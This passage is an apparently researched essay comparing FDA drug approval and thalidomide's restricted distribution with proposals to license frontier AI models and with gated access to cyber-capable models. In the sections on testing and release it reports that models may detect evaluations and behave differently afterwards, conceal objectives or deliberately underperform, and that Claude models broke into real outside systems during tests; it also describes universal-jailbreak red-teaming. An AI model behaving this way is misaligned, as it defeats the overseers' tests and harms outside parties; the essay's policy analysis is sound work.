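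Review deadlines can also hurt safety. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) found that FDA approvals clustered just before deadlines and that those drugs later had more safety problems. FDA staff had disputed an earlier version of this finding. The agency is now trying to speed up reviews further with priority vouchers for selected companies, but PharmaVoice reports that the agency has had to delay two of these reviews over concerns about safety and effectiveness.

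### How much proof for which disease?

The FDA's usual statistical standard is much the same for drugs that treat a deadly cancer as for drugs that treat a mild complaint. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated which standard would do patients the least harm. They assumed that, before the trial, a drug was equally likely to work or to do nothing except cause side effects. They measured harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death).

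On this scale, the side effects of an ineffective drug harm each patient by 0.07, based on the average harm from medical treatment in the United States. Rejecting a drug that works leaves each patient with the full burden of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which many men live with for years.

Suppose the trial leaves a probability p that the drug works. Approving it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × 0.07, because it may be useless. Rejecting a pancreatic cancer drug has an expected harm of p × 0.71, because it may work. Approval is therefore better whenever p is above 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or 9%. For prostate cancer, where rejecting a drug that works does a harm of only 0.05, p has to be above 0.07/(0.07 + 0.05), or 58%.

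Instead of this probability, regulators usually consider how often a useless drug would pass the trial by luck, and conventionally allow 2.5%. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated the best value of this "false approval rate" for 25 diseases, along with the best size for each trial, since a larger trial exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and delays one that may work. The table gives five of their results, with the required probability calculated as above.

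| Disease | Burden per patient | Approve if the chance that the drug works exceeds | Best false approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 0.27 | 21% | 8.1% |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |

In the published version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) revised the best rates of approving useless drugs to 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The rate for pancreatic cancer is high because a patient who will soon die without treatment loses much less from taking a useless drug than from missing one that works. For milder diseases, the usual 2.5% is too lenient.

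The direction of this result is more convincing than the exact numbers. The model assumes that a working drug removes the whole burden of the disease, but many cancer drugs add only weeks or months of life. If a pancreatic cancer drug relieved only a tenth of the burden, the same formulas would give a best rate of about 3.5%, close to the usual standard. The best rate also depends on the drug's odds of working, as estimated before the trial. If those odds were 60% instead of 50%, the best rate for pancreatic cancer would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%.

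The FDA also varies how much proof it requires. It has traditionally wanted two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both only once in 1,600 attempts (0.025 × 0.025). For deadly diseases, it has often accepted one trial, and sometimes one without a comparison group.

### Has the law saved lives?

In the Cato Institute article, Dale Gieringer estimated that the FDA's extra caution, compared with foreign regulators, prevented at most 10,000 casualties per decade, while its delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade. As the wide range suggests, such totals are uncertain. They depend on how many lives are credited to a few drugs, and the early estimates for some of those drugs were wrong.

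The best example is practolol, a heart drug from a class called beta blockers, which was available in Britain but not in the United States. William Wardell, the pharmacologist who made the drug lag famous, estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. By the mid-1970s British doctors had found that practolol could damage patients' eyes and skin and scar the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Wardell was right about beta blockers in general. In a Norwegian trial published in 1981, 98 heart attack survivors died on a related drug, timolol, against 152 on a placebo, and the FDA approved timolol for such patients that year. Some Americans probably died for lack of beta blockers in the 1970s, but nobody could be sure which of the drugs would save them until someone ran a trial like the Norwegian one.

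The law's benefits are hard to count for a similar reason. If a company abandons a dangerous drug because it knows the FDA would ask for trials, the people the drug would have killed never find out. No study has measured this effect well enough to show whether the 1962 law has prevented more deaths than it has caused. The evidence shows that the law made new drugs scarcer and more expensive, and it is a good argument for accepting weaker proof when a disease is deadly and has no treatment. It is a much weaker argument for abolishing proof before sale, because the main comparison is with Britain, where officials also reviewed the safety of new drugs.

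Regulators can sometimes approve products faster without accepting weaker proof. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economic study, credits the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits. The companies had still tested those vaccines in controlled trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. They saved much of the time by overlapping stages of the work and manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

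## Should advanced AI need approval before release?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration might let companies release advanced AI models only after the models were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Thierer and Chilson, who have opposed AI licensing since 2023, quote and attack the remark in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. The administration soon backed away from the idea, but by December Congress had three bills before it that would let officials block a dangerous model.

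*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. By this definition, California's disclosure law is not approval regulation, because officials who read a worrying report can't stop the release. A licence that required no testing would not count either.

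The FDA's veto gives drug companies a reason to test properly, because they can't sell a drug without running the trials the agency wants, in the form it wants. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a firm with a successful drug will soon need approval again. AI developers release new models far more often, which should make them even keener to keep a regulator's trust. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts the veto with fines, which rich technology companies can treat as a cost of doing business. The FDA has less power once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 85 follow-up studies that companies owed on drugs approved in 2008, of which they had completed 26 five years later.

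Carpenter and Ezell also list the conditions that have made approval work for drugs. The regulator can say exactly what it is judging and who makes it. It can measure the risks, see which tests a company runs, and catch firms that try to evade review. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others, but Carpenter and Ezell don't treat that as proof that approval is impossible, because drug law helped create several of the conditions it now relies on.

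### What exactly would the regulator approve?

A drug application covers a particular molecule at stated doses for a stated disease. Thousands of patients take the same substance, so reviewers can calculate a rate of harm. An AI model is much easier to change. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can alter its behaviour. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, can give it abilities it lacked when it was tested. Requiring approval for every change would make developers wait for permission to fix a bug, but requiring it for none would let them get a mild version approved and then make it dangerous.

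The FDA already handles updates to approved products on a smaller scale, in medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers can tell the agency in advance which changes they plan and how they will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. Frontier AI developers could do the same for their updates. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

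AI Now concludes that the FDA's approach fits particular applications better than the general models underneath them. A program that reads chest X-rays does one task, and a regulator can compare its mistakes with those of radiologists. Nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general model, and AI Now suggests that regulators of these models could learn more from how financial rules treat risks to the whole banking system. This is sensible advice for most harms. But someone who wants help designing a pathogen will not submit that application for review, so only a check on the general model could catch the danger.

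AI Now also wants developers to prove that their products work, as drug companies have had to do since 1962. That is reasonable for the X-ray program but much harder for a general model, whose benefits depend on millions of different uses.

### Can tests measure the danger?

FDA reviewers know most of the harms they are looking for. If a new pill might damage the liver, they know which blood tests would reveal the damage and can estimate how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell see the lack of anything similar for catastrophic risk from AI as perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving AI models. Nobody has a settled set of warning signs or a large sample of past cases, and some possible harms may be ones nobody has thought of.

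Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests missed the danger because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teamers can likewise test only for disasters they imagine.

Unlike a drug, an AI model may also be able to detect that it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. By late 2026 Anthropic was warning investors about models that concealed their objectives. A good test result can therefore mean either that a model is safe or that it detected the test. Researchers may eventually be able to distinguish these cases by studying a model's internal workings, but no regulator could yet base a decision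 on that method alone.

Tests of what a model can do are more useful than tests of what it will choose to do. Officials can give a model a practice computer network to attack and see whether it breaks in. Success shows that the model has that ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since better scaffolding might have helped it or it might have held back on purpose.

Going by METR's October review of Anthropic, a regulator could have approved the company's July models because they weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm on their own. But the regulator would have had little basis for judging a more capable successor.

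Regulators still have to decide what to do while tests remain weak. Carpenter and Ezell warn against banning a product simply because someone can imagine it ending the world, since under such a rule an imagined scenario would outweigh any amount of evidence.

### Danger before release

An AI model can do harm before its developer sells it, whereas a drug that fails its trials hurts nobody if it stays on the shelf. Thieves can copy the model's weights, and the company can use it for its own research. Tests can also go wrong. Claude models broke into real outside systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and a veto over release would not have prevented that.

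Drug law offers a partial answer, because the FDA's control begins with a company's plans to test a drug on people, well before the first sale. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to get permission before training a very large model or using it internally. A milder proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have officials track how well AI systems can develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would do the tracking.

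### Could developers avoid the regulator?

Only a few well-known companies build the leading models, which makes approval more practical. Large training runs also need data centres, whose owners could report the runs. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a rule that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing will gradually miss more of the dangerous ones.

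Foreign developers are a bigger problem. East Germany largely escaped thalidomide by never approving it, even though West Germans were taking the drug freely. But refusing to approve an AI model would not protect a country from someone abroad who used the model to attack its power grid. Requiring approval in one country would therefore do much less good for AI than it does for drugs, unless other countries adopted similar rules.

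Carpenter and Ezell point out that European drug regulation was long weaker than American regulation, but Europe moved towards the stricter system. This is the opposite of what critics often predict for AI, which is that AI developers would move to wherever the rules are weakest. The precedent is encouraging, though the change took decades.

Enforcement also requires staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds of figures every quarter. No government watches AI developers nearly as closely.

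### A scheme based on aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out in detail how approval could work. Its proposed process is modeled mainly on that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. The process would apply to any model a developer planned to train with more than a set amount of computing power.

Before training, the developer would describe the model, forecast how its abilities would grow, and prove that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. Training could not begin until the regulator authorised it. During the supervised training, the regulator and developer would draw up a "certification basis". The regulator would list every requirement the model had to meet, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. For example, one requirement might be that the model gives an untrained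 person no real help in making a nerve agent. The experiment could give novices a harmless task of similar difficulty and let only half of them use the model.

After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating the conditions of its release, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards. The report also recommends estimating a model's abilities at intervals during training. Growth much faster than the developer had forecast would itself be a warning sign.

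The scheme deals well with danger before release but doesn't solve the measurement problem. The report lists five main challenges, including writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably test them. Another concern in the report is that companies might use unapproved models internally.

The aviation record is also less reassuring than it looks. *Certified Safe* notes that only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the 346 people killed in Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the checking to Boeing. An AI regulator without its own experts would face the same pressure to rely on the developer.

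### The case against an FDA for AI

Thierer and Chilson's most basic objection is that a drug has a specific purpose, while an AI model has countless uses, most of them harmless and many of them valuable. Delaying a heart drug hurts heart patients, but delaying a model could hold back medical diagnosis, drug research, cybersecurity and much else at once. They also ask what "proven safe" would mean, who would decide, and how long the proof would take.

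This last question shows a flaw in Hassett's comparison. The FDA requires companies to prove that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, not that the drug is harmless. A regulator that required AI developers to prove their models safe, without considering the models' benefits to people, would be stricter than the FDA.

Thierer and Chilson contrast the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months that a model typically stays current. This comparison overstates the FDA's share of the delay, because most of those years go on research and trials, and the agency's own review usually takes about a year or less. But the FDA's rules are part of the reason for the trials, and even a short review matters for such a short-lived product. A 90-day review would take up 20–30% of the time a model stays current, and a 30-day review 7–10%.

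Supporters of approval can answer that users would still have the previous model while they waited. A programmer would lose only the improvement, unlike a patient waiting for the first treatment for a fatal disease, who has no alternative. The delay could still matter, for example if the new model would have found a flaw in hospital software before criminals did. Thierer and Chilson themselves support early access for cybersecurity defenders, and a regulator could allow that during a review.

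Opponents of required approval also argue that officials will be too cautious, and the history of drug approval supports this. A firm deadline for each decision would limit delays, though the FDA's experience suggests that deadlines can make approvals less safe.

Start-ups often can't afford the lawyers and long waits that large companies can. AI Now, which is far more sympathetic to regulation, agrees that the FDA's hurdles reduce competition. Legislators could exempt smaller developers. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, a developer would need an annual outside audit only if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill. But a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would then be exempt too. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval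 may work only in an industry with few firms. If they are right, the concentration that Thierer and Chilson fear would make the regulator's job easier, and legislators would have to choose how much concentration to accept.

Thierer and Chilson object on legal grounds that AI models produce speech. American courts are very hostile to "prior restraint", in which the government forbids speech in advance, and requiring a licence for a tool that produces speech might count as prior restraint. AI Now takes the problem seriously and suggests controlling the sale of products instead of their marketing. What the regulator tests for would probably matter too. Refusing a model because it could break into power stations would be much easier to defend in court than refusing it for the political opinions it expresses.

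Thierer and Chilson want the government to support voluntary tests, shared standards and quick responses to specific threats instead of requiring approval before release. A voluntary system can work while companies' interests match the public's, but it is weakest when a test shows that a company should hold back its most profitable product.

### How Washington settled on a voluntary review

After Hassett's remark, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, promised that the president would keep empowering innovators, "not bureaucracy". His staff were preparing something much milder than an FDA for AI, and even that nearly failed. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited technology executives to watch President Trump sign an order on 21 May, then cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. David Sacks,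 the president's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on fears that a voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up.

The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but doubted that CAISI had enough staff. They cited Chilson, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, officials would be examining about six models at any time if reviews took 90 days, or about two if they took 30.

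On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", rather than before releasing it to the public. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The framework would therefore not cover a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

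The order's text supports the White House's position that it does not impose licensing. It states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials can examine a model if its developer agrees, but they can't block its release, so the order meets neither half of Carpenter and Ezell's definition.

Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that opponents of a settled process may get something worse. Officials will still want to see powerful models, but will get access through private deals whose terms vary from case to case. If a model then causes a disaster, a frightened government will write rules in a hurry. The history of drug law supports this last point, since Congress passed its main drug safety laws after the Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters.

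In September the administration added a second executive order and an accord with industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the accord. In early December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

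### The bills in Congress

Some senators wanted to go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let officials block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Casar proposed their own bill the same month. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). That month, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for approval like the FDA's.

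Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. A month later, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three most serious proposals. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal use as well as release | Set safety standards, block release of an unacceptably dangerous model, and limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities |
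| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |

MONITOR comes closest to modern drug law, because a company would have to wait for permission. The other two, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, rely more on officials stopping a model, much as the FDA had to object to a new drug to keep it off the market under the 1938 law. That makes delay less likely, but a dangerous model could get through if the regulator was slow or understaffed.

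If independent organisations did the testing, the government would not have to hire hundreds of specialists, but developers might favour the most lenient testers. To prevent this, the July version of FRONTIER provided for a new official to license and oversee the testers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). SAFE would avoid the problem by using government staff, if the government could recruit them.

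SAFE is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other rules would not apply for 18 months. Even if Trump signed it in January 2027, those rules would not take effect until July 2028, and companies could release and replace a whole generation of models before then. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they would need his signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

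### What a regulator could borrow, and what it would still need

The most useful part of drug approval as a precedent for AI is that the regulator can both require tests and refuse approval. This would work best for models that companies run on their own computers, because a developer could withdraw a model within hours if the regulator had approved it by mistake. Models with published weights would need stricter review, since their release is permanent. An AI regulator could also have the right to see a company's full test results, as the FDA does, and companies could be required to register their tests, as drug companies register their trials.

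The FDA's statistical methods work less well for AI. They can measure how often a model gives bad medical advice, but not how likely a future model is to cause a catastrophe. A regulator also can't approve a model once and assume that the product will stay the same.

Before an approval law could work well, Congress would have to decide what result is bad enough to stop a release. The regulator would need examiners who could run their own tests and who didn't depend on the developer for their next job. Developers would need security good enough to prevent theft of a model during the review. Governments would need a way to detect large training runs, including those in other countries.

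Drug regulators developed their methods over decades. A 1906 law let federal officials remove dangerous medicines from sale, 32 years before they could block new ones. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop in a similar way, with officials learning from lighter rules how to write better ones. But they acknowledge that the most severe risks may leave no chance to recover and learn.

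Officials could reduce that problem by starting with the dangers they can already test for. A law could require approval for models that might greatly help someone break into critical computer systems or make a biological weapon, and set a firm deadline for each decision. Approval would not show whether a model secretly pursued aims of its own. But officials would gain practice in refusing products, and developers would have a reason to pay for better tests.

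## Can a dangerous product be sold safely to selected users?

A regulator can allow a dangerous product to be sold only to selected users. Under restricted distribution, a company may sell a medicine only through registered prescribers and pharmacies, to patients who meet set conditions. Thalidomide has been sold this way in the United States since 1998. In 2026 the leading AI companies relied on a similar arrangement, gated access, in which they released a model or one of its abilities only to vetted users or for vetted purposes.

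### Why thalidomide came back

In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor at a leprosy hospital in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to a patient to help him sleep through his pain, and the man's sores unexpectedly began to heal within days. He had erythema nodosum leprosum (ENL), a complication of leprosy that causes fever and painful lumps under the skin and can damage nerves. Sheskin reported the drug's effect on ENL in 1965, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

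Celgene, then a small New Jersey company, won American approval for this use in July 1998. By then some Americans with AIDS were getting thalidomide through informal buyers' clubs, hoping it would stop them from wasting away. Refusing approval would have let that trade continue, with nobody checking whether the buyers were pregnant.

Far more people needed thalidomide for multiple myeloma. In 1999 researchers reported giving it to 84 patients with advanced myeloma, most of whom had relapsed after other treatment. In about a third of the 84, the drug cut the abnormal protein that the cancer produces by at least a quarter. The FDA approved thalidomide with a steroid for myeloma in 2006.

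These benefits and the danger come from the same action of the drug, so better manufacturing could not have separated them. Thalidomide attaches to a protein called cereblon and causes cells to destroy certain other proteins. Myeloma cells die without two of those proteins, and an embryo needs another to form its limbs. AI raises a similar difficulty in computer security, because a model that can find a software flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. When a maker can't remove the danger without losing much of the benefit, it can still try to control who uses the product.

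### How a patient gets the drug

Celgene called its programme the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (STEPS). In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require such programmes under the name Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), and STEPS later became a REMS. Some details have changed since, but the main steps are the same.

Suppose a 35-year-old woman has myeloma. Only a doctor certified by the programme can prescribe thalidomide for her. The doctor explains the danger, and she signs an agreement and joins a register. Celgene's 2004 label, *Thalomid PI*, allowed such a woman to take the drug only if other treatments were unsuitable and she could reliably follow instructions. She must use two methods of contraception at once, starting four weeks before treatment, or abstain from sex with men.

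She also needs two negative pregnancy tests before she starts, as Mahesri, Sarpatwari and colleagues describe. The second must be in the 24 hours before the first prescription. She then takes a weekly test for four weeks, and after that one every four weeks, or every two if her periods are irregular.

The pharmacy must also be certified, and it needs the programme's authorisation before it can dispense any capsules, up to a maximum of 28 days' supply. Lenalidomide, a close relative of thalidomide, has similar rules, and the pharmacy's confirmation number expires after 24 hours. Manuals.plus' *lenalidomide REMS Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* also rules out automatic refills and telephone prescriptions. The 28-day limit helps enforce the tests, since a woman who skips one can't collect next month's capsules.

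According to the FDA's 2013 documents, a woman who takes thalidomide and could become pregnant promises to complete a confidential survey every month and return unused capsules. If she becomes pregnant, she must stop the drug at once, and her doctor must report the pregnancy. Men must register too. Thalidomide passes into semen, so a man taking it must use a condom with any woman who could become pregnant, even if he has had a vasectomy.

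### How well has it worked?

About 124,000 people registered with STEPS in its first six years, of whom about 6,000 were women who could become pregnant. A review by FDA and Celgene staff found very few confirmed pregnancies, and most positive tests were false positives. The reviewers knew of no baby born with the typical injuries. By the rule of three, no injured babies among 6,000 women would put the rate below about 1 in 2,000, provided all cases were reported to the programme.

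The rules don't fully explain why so few patients became pregnant. Most people with myeloma are over 60, and younger patients may be too ill to conceive. The acne drug isotretinoin, which also causes severe birth defects, is a harder test because many of the people who take it are young and healthy. Since 2006 Americans have had to get it through iPLEDGE, a programme much like STEPS, with monthly pregnancy tests and two forms of contraception. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* reports more than 4,600 pregnancies under iPLEDGE between 2006 and 2017. The yearly pregnancy rate settled at 0.3% to 0.5%, and the programme did not significantly reduce fetal exposure to the drug compared with the looser programme it replaced. At that rate, 6,000 women would have 18 to 30 pregnancies a year.

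Programmes like these also depend on what patients say about themselves. In a small survey of American women taking isotretinoin, published in 2014, about three in ten of those who were sexually active had not followed the contraception rules. A woman who fears losing a cancer drug has a strong reason to say she is following the rules, and she may never report an early miscarriage. Pregnancy tests are better evidence because they don't rely on her honesty, but they show that prevention has failed only after she is pregnant.

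The evidence for restricted programmes in general is no stronger. In 2013 the US health department's inspector general doubted they were effective, and *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* calls the evidence so far mixed. The FDA still had 63 drugs or drug classes under a REMS in May 2023, nearly all with restrictions beyond leaflets and letters.

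### Thalidomide under looser control

Brazil withdrew thalidomide in 1962 but approved it for ENL in 1965. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, rules for prescribing and dispensing the drug came only in 1997 and 1998. Parliament passed a law on its use in 2003, and the health regulator issued stricter rules in 2011.

Thalidomide continued to injure children in the meantime. *Teratogens*, a review of drugs that harm embryos, cites a Latin American birth-defects register that recorded 34 cases of thalidomide injury in South America from the 1960s to the 1990s. Brazil had 33, and most of the mothers were taking the drug for leprosy. Brazilian doctors reported three more cases between 2005 and 2010. In one, a pregnant woman had taken tablets prescribed for her mother, who had myeloma.

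Comparing Brazil with the United States does not isolate the effect of the rules. Brazil would probably have had more exposed pregnancies even with identical controls, because it has had tens of thousands of new leprosy cases a year, many of them in young women, while the United States has had a few hundred at most. But the American system also leaves fewer spare tablets in the house, because it counsels every patient, limits supplies to 28 days and takes back unused capsules. The case of the woman who took her mother's tablets is good evidence for that feature.

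### What the restrictions cost

The burden falls on patients who pose little risk as well as on those who could become pregnant. A 75-year-old man with myeloma still has to register, answer surveys and get a new prescription every four weeks. If he stops treatment early, he can return the remaining capsules at Celgene's expense but gets no refund.

The FDA seems to have decided that it had imposed such programmes too widely. According to *Don’t sell out safety*, which defends the programmes, in 2011 the agency began to release 145 of the original 222 drugs from REMS requirements. It has since reserved REMS mainly for the most dangerous medicines.

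Restricted distribution can also protect a company from competition. A firm that wants to sell a cheap generic copy must compare it with samples of the original to show that both deliver the same amount of drug to the blood. It would normally buy the samples from a wholesaler, but wholesalers could not freely sell thalidomide. In 2014 the generic manufacturer Mylan sued Celgene for refusing to supply samples of thalidomide and lenalidomide. *Another REMS Antitrust Lawsuit* (Karst, 2014) reports Mylan's allegation that Celgene had used the safety programme as a "pretext" for refusing, even after the FDA had assessed Mylan's own precautions.

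Celgene replied that antitrust law gave Mylan no claim. The FTC, which enforces that law, filed a brief pointing out that Congress had told the FDA not to use these programmes to block or delay generics. In December 2014 a federal judge dismissed Mylan's claim that Celgene had conspired with its distributors but let the main case proceed. Law360's *MYLAN PHARMACEUTICALS, INC. v. CELGENE CORPORATION* reports that the judge later indicated Celgene could probably be liable for its conduct after Mylan's testing plans won approval, but not for its earlier conduct.

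That distinction is sensible. Celgene had a real safety reason to withhold samples of a drug that deforms embryos until someone had checked Mylan's precautions. After that, the reason was weak, because Mylan could have handled the samples under the same kind of controls.

Celgene settled with Mylan in 2019 for $62 million, so no jury decided the case. Patients and insurers brought a class action over high prices, and their lawyers said an earlier generic could have saved them more than $3 billion. Celgene agreed to pay them $55 million, then withdrew after 80 plaintiffs chose to sue separately, according to ChemDiv's *Celgene backs out of $55M class action settlement*. Celgene later settled for $34 million.

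Another complaint, published by FDAnews (2017), alleged that Celgene had fraudulently obtained patents on the safety procedures, so that competitors could not copy them without risking a lawsuit. The cases were settled, so these accusations remain unproven. Congress still thought the general problem serious enough to pass the CREATES Act in December 2019, which lets generic companies sue for samples.

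### How AI companies restricted their models in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access only to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, rather than putting the model on general sale. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted defenders to repair their systems first.

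Two months later, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was available only to approved users. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead. At first this happened to most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, though it affected fewer than 5% of sessions overall.

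Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and did not find one. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible, and aims to make such attacks take enough time and resources that it can catch them.

The government then restricted access much more abruptly, ordering Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals from both models. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Defenders lost a tool they had begun to rely on, and general access returned only at the start of July. A company cannot restrict access by nationality if it has never recorded its users'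 nationality, which is a good reason to decide what to check before selling the product.

By October Anthropic had replaced its partner list with the three levels of access for security work described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. The lowest level covers defensive tasks such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply by showing a government identity document and describing their work. The middle level covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and only organisations can apply. They must show evidence of their expertise and confirm that they run background checks, and they can normally have up to 75 users. The highest level covers testing systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

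Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a separate life sciences programme through which vetted researchers can apply for abilities that the public version blocks.

OpenAI initially offered wider access than Anthropic. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was trying to make its security tools widely available to verified users, while Anthropic had limited access to roughly 40 organisations. By May OpenAI had three levels of access, from ordinary use to a version trained to refuse fewer security requests. It became more cautious as its models improved. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of approved customers and rated the model's hacking ability "Critical". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model built working attacks for 948 of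 1,724 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers to the research they described in their applications. They must name someone to watch for insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

### Comparing the two systems

| | Thalidomide in the United States | Gated AI models |
|---|---|---|
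| Whom the programme checks | Every prescriber, pharmacy and patient | The organisation or individual applying; organisations then choose their own users |
| What it monitors | Pregnancy tests and patients' reports | Requests to the model and its answers |
| Who suffers if it fails | Usually one unborn child | Possibly many people with no connection to the user |
| Whether users can copy the product | No, but they can share capsules | No, unless they steal the model's weights |
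| Who runs it | The maker, on terms the FDA approves and enforces | The developer, mostly on its own terms |

A pregnancy test checks for almost exactly what matters when prescribing thalidomide, but no similar test can show whether a security researcher intends to commit a crime. AI companies therefore check things that tend to go with good intentions, such as a registered business, a professional certificate or a record of reporting flaws. These checks will stop many impostors, but they do little against a dishonest employee at a respectable firm. For much of the rest of the vetting, companies rely on an organisation's own word that its accounts are secure and its devices are controlled, which has some of the same weaknesses as relying on a patient's answers to a survey.

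AI companies can monitor use much more closely than drug companies can. Celgene can't see whether a couple uses a condom, but an AI company can record each request and check it for misuse. Anthropic requires customers to let it store Mythos traffic for 30 days by default, though some customers are exempt. But records alone are not enough. Anthropic held the transcripts of Claude's January break-in for months before anyone noticed the break-in.

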